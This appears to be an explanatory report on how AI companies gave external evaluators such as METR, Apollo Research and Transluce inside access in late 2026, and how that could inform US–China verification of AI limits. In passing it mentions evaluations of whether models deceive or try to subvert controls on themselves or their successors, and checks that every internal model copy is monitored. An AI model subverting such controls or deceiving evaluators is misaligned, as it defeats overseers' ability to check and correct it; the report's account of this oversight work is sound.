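American AI companies began to give outsiders much more access in late 2026. In September, six of them signed an accord with the White House that included a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed to in December. Each is to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

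Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, "employee-like access". Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that the team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place in the largest banks. The company can't veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

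METR has already used this access to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thinks the models may already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An agreement between governments would lead to similar disputes, because a threshold that seems clear on paper can be hard to apply to a real model.

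OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November, the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour.

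OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the pilot may satisfy the White House accord but not Altman's promise. Apollo Research did secure the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, so readers will at least know how much it could see.

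Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for giving external evaluators access during development, because tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Evaluators who work inside a company can also check its procedures, for example whether it monitors every copy of a model it runs internally.

### What a rival government would still need

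A foreign government would have little reason to trust METR's findings. METR is an American organisation that works at Anthropic by agreement with the company, and China had no part in choosing it. Chinese officials would want inspectors they trusted, and American officials would want equal access to Moonshot and Zhipu AI.

Anthropic says it cannot publicly share commercially sensitive information, and gives "compute or training information" as an example. A government checking a compute limit would need at least some of that information, or a proof based on it.

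The conflict over secrecy has already arisen between an American company and an American evaluator. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The problem would be much more serious if the inspector were Chinese.

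Evaluators at a few companies cannot show that nobody is developing dangerous AI elsewhere. A rival state would want to know about secret government projects and unregistered data centres, which no company can open to inspection. Finding them would take chip counts, intelligence and a right to visit suspected sites.

Embedded evaluators are learning which records matter, how staff react to outsiders and which redactions make a conclusion impossible to check. Two governments could use this experience to design inspections that reveal less.

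IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, which the two countries could practise before they had any limits to enforce. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as a precedent. In that experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. The two governments had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but disagreed about how to measure the size of the explosions. The treaty came into force in 1990, after they agreed on methods.

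In an AI version of the experiment, each government could choose an old training run and let the other estimate the run's size from power and network records. They could then compare the estimates with the true figures. If the models were already obsolete, neither side would reveal much.
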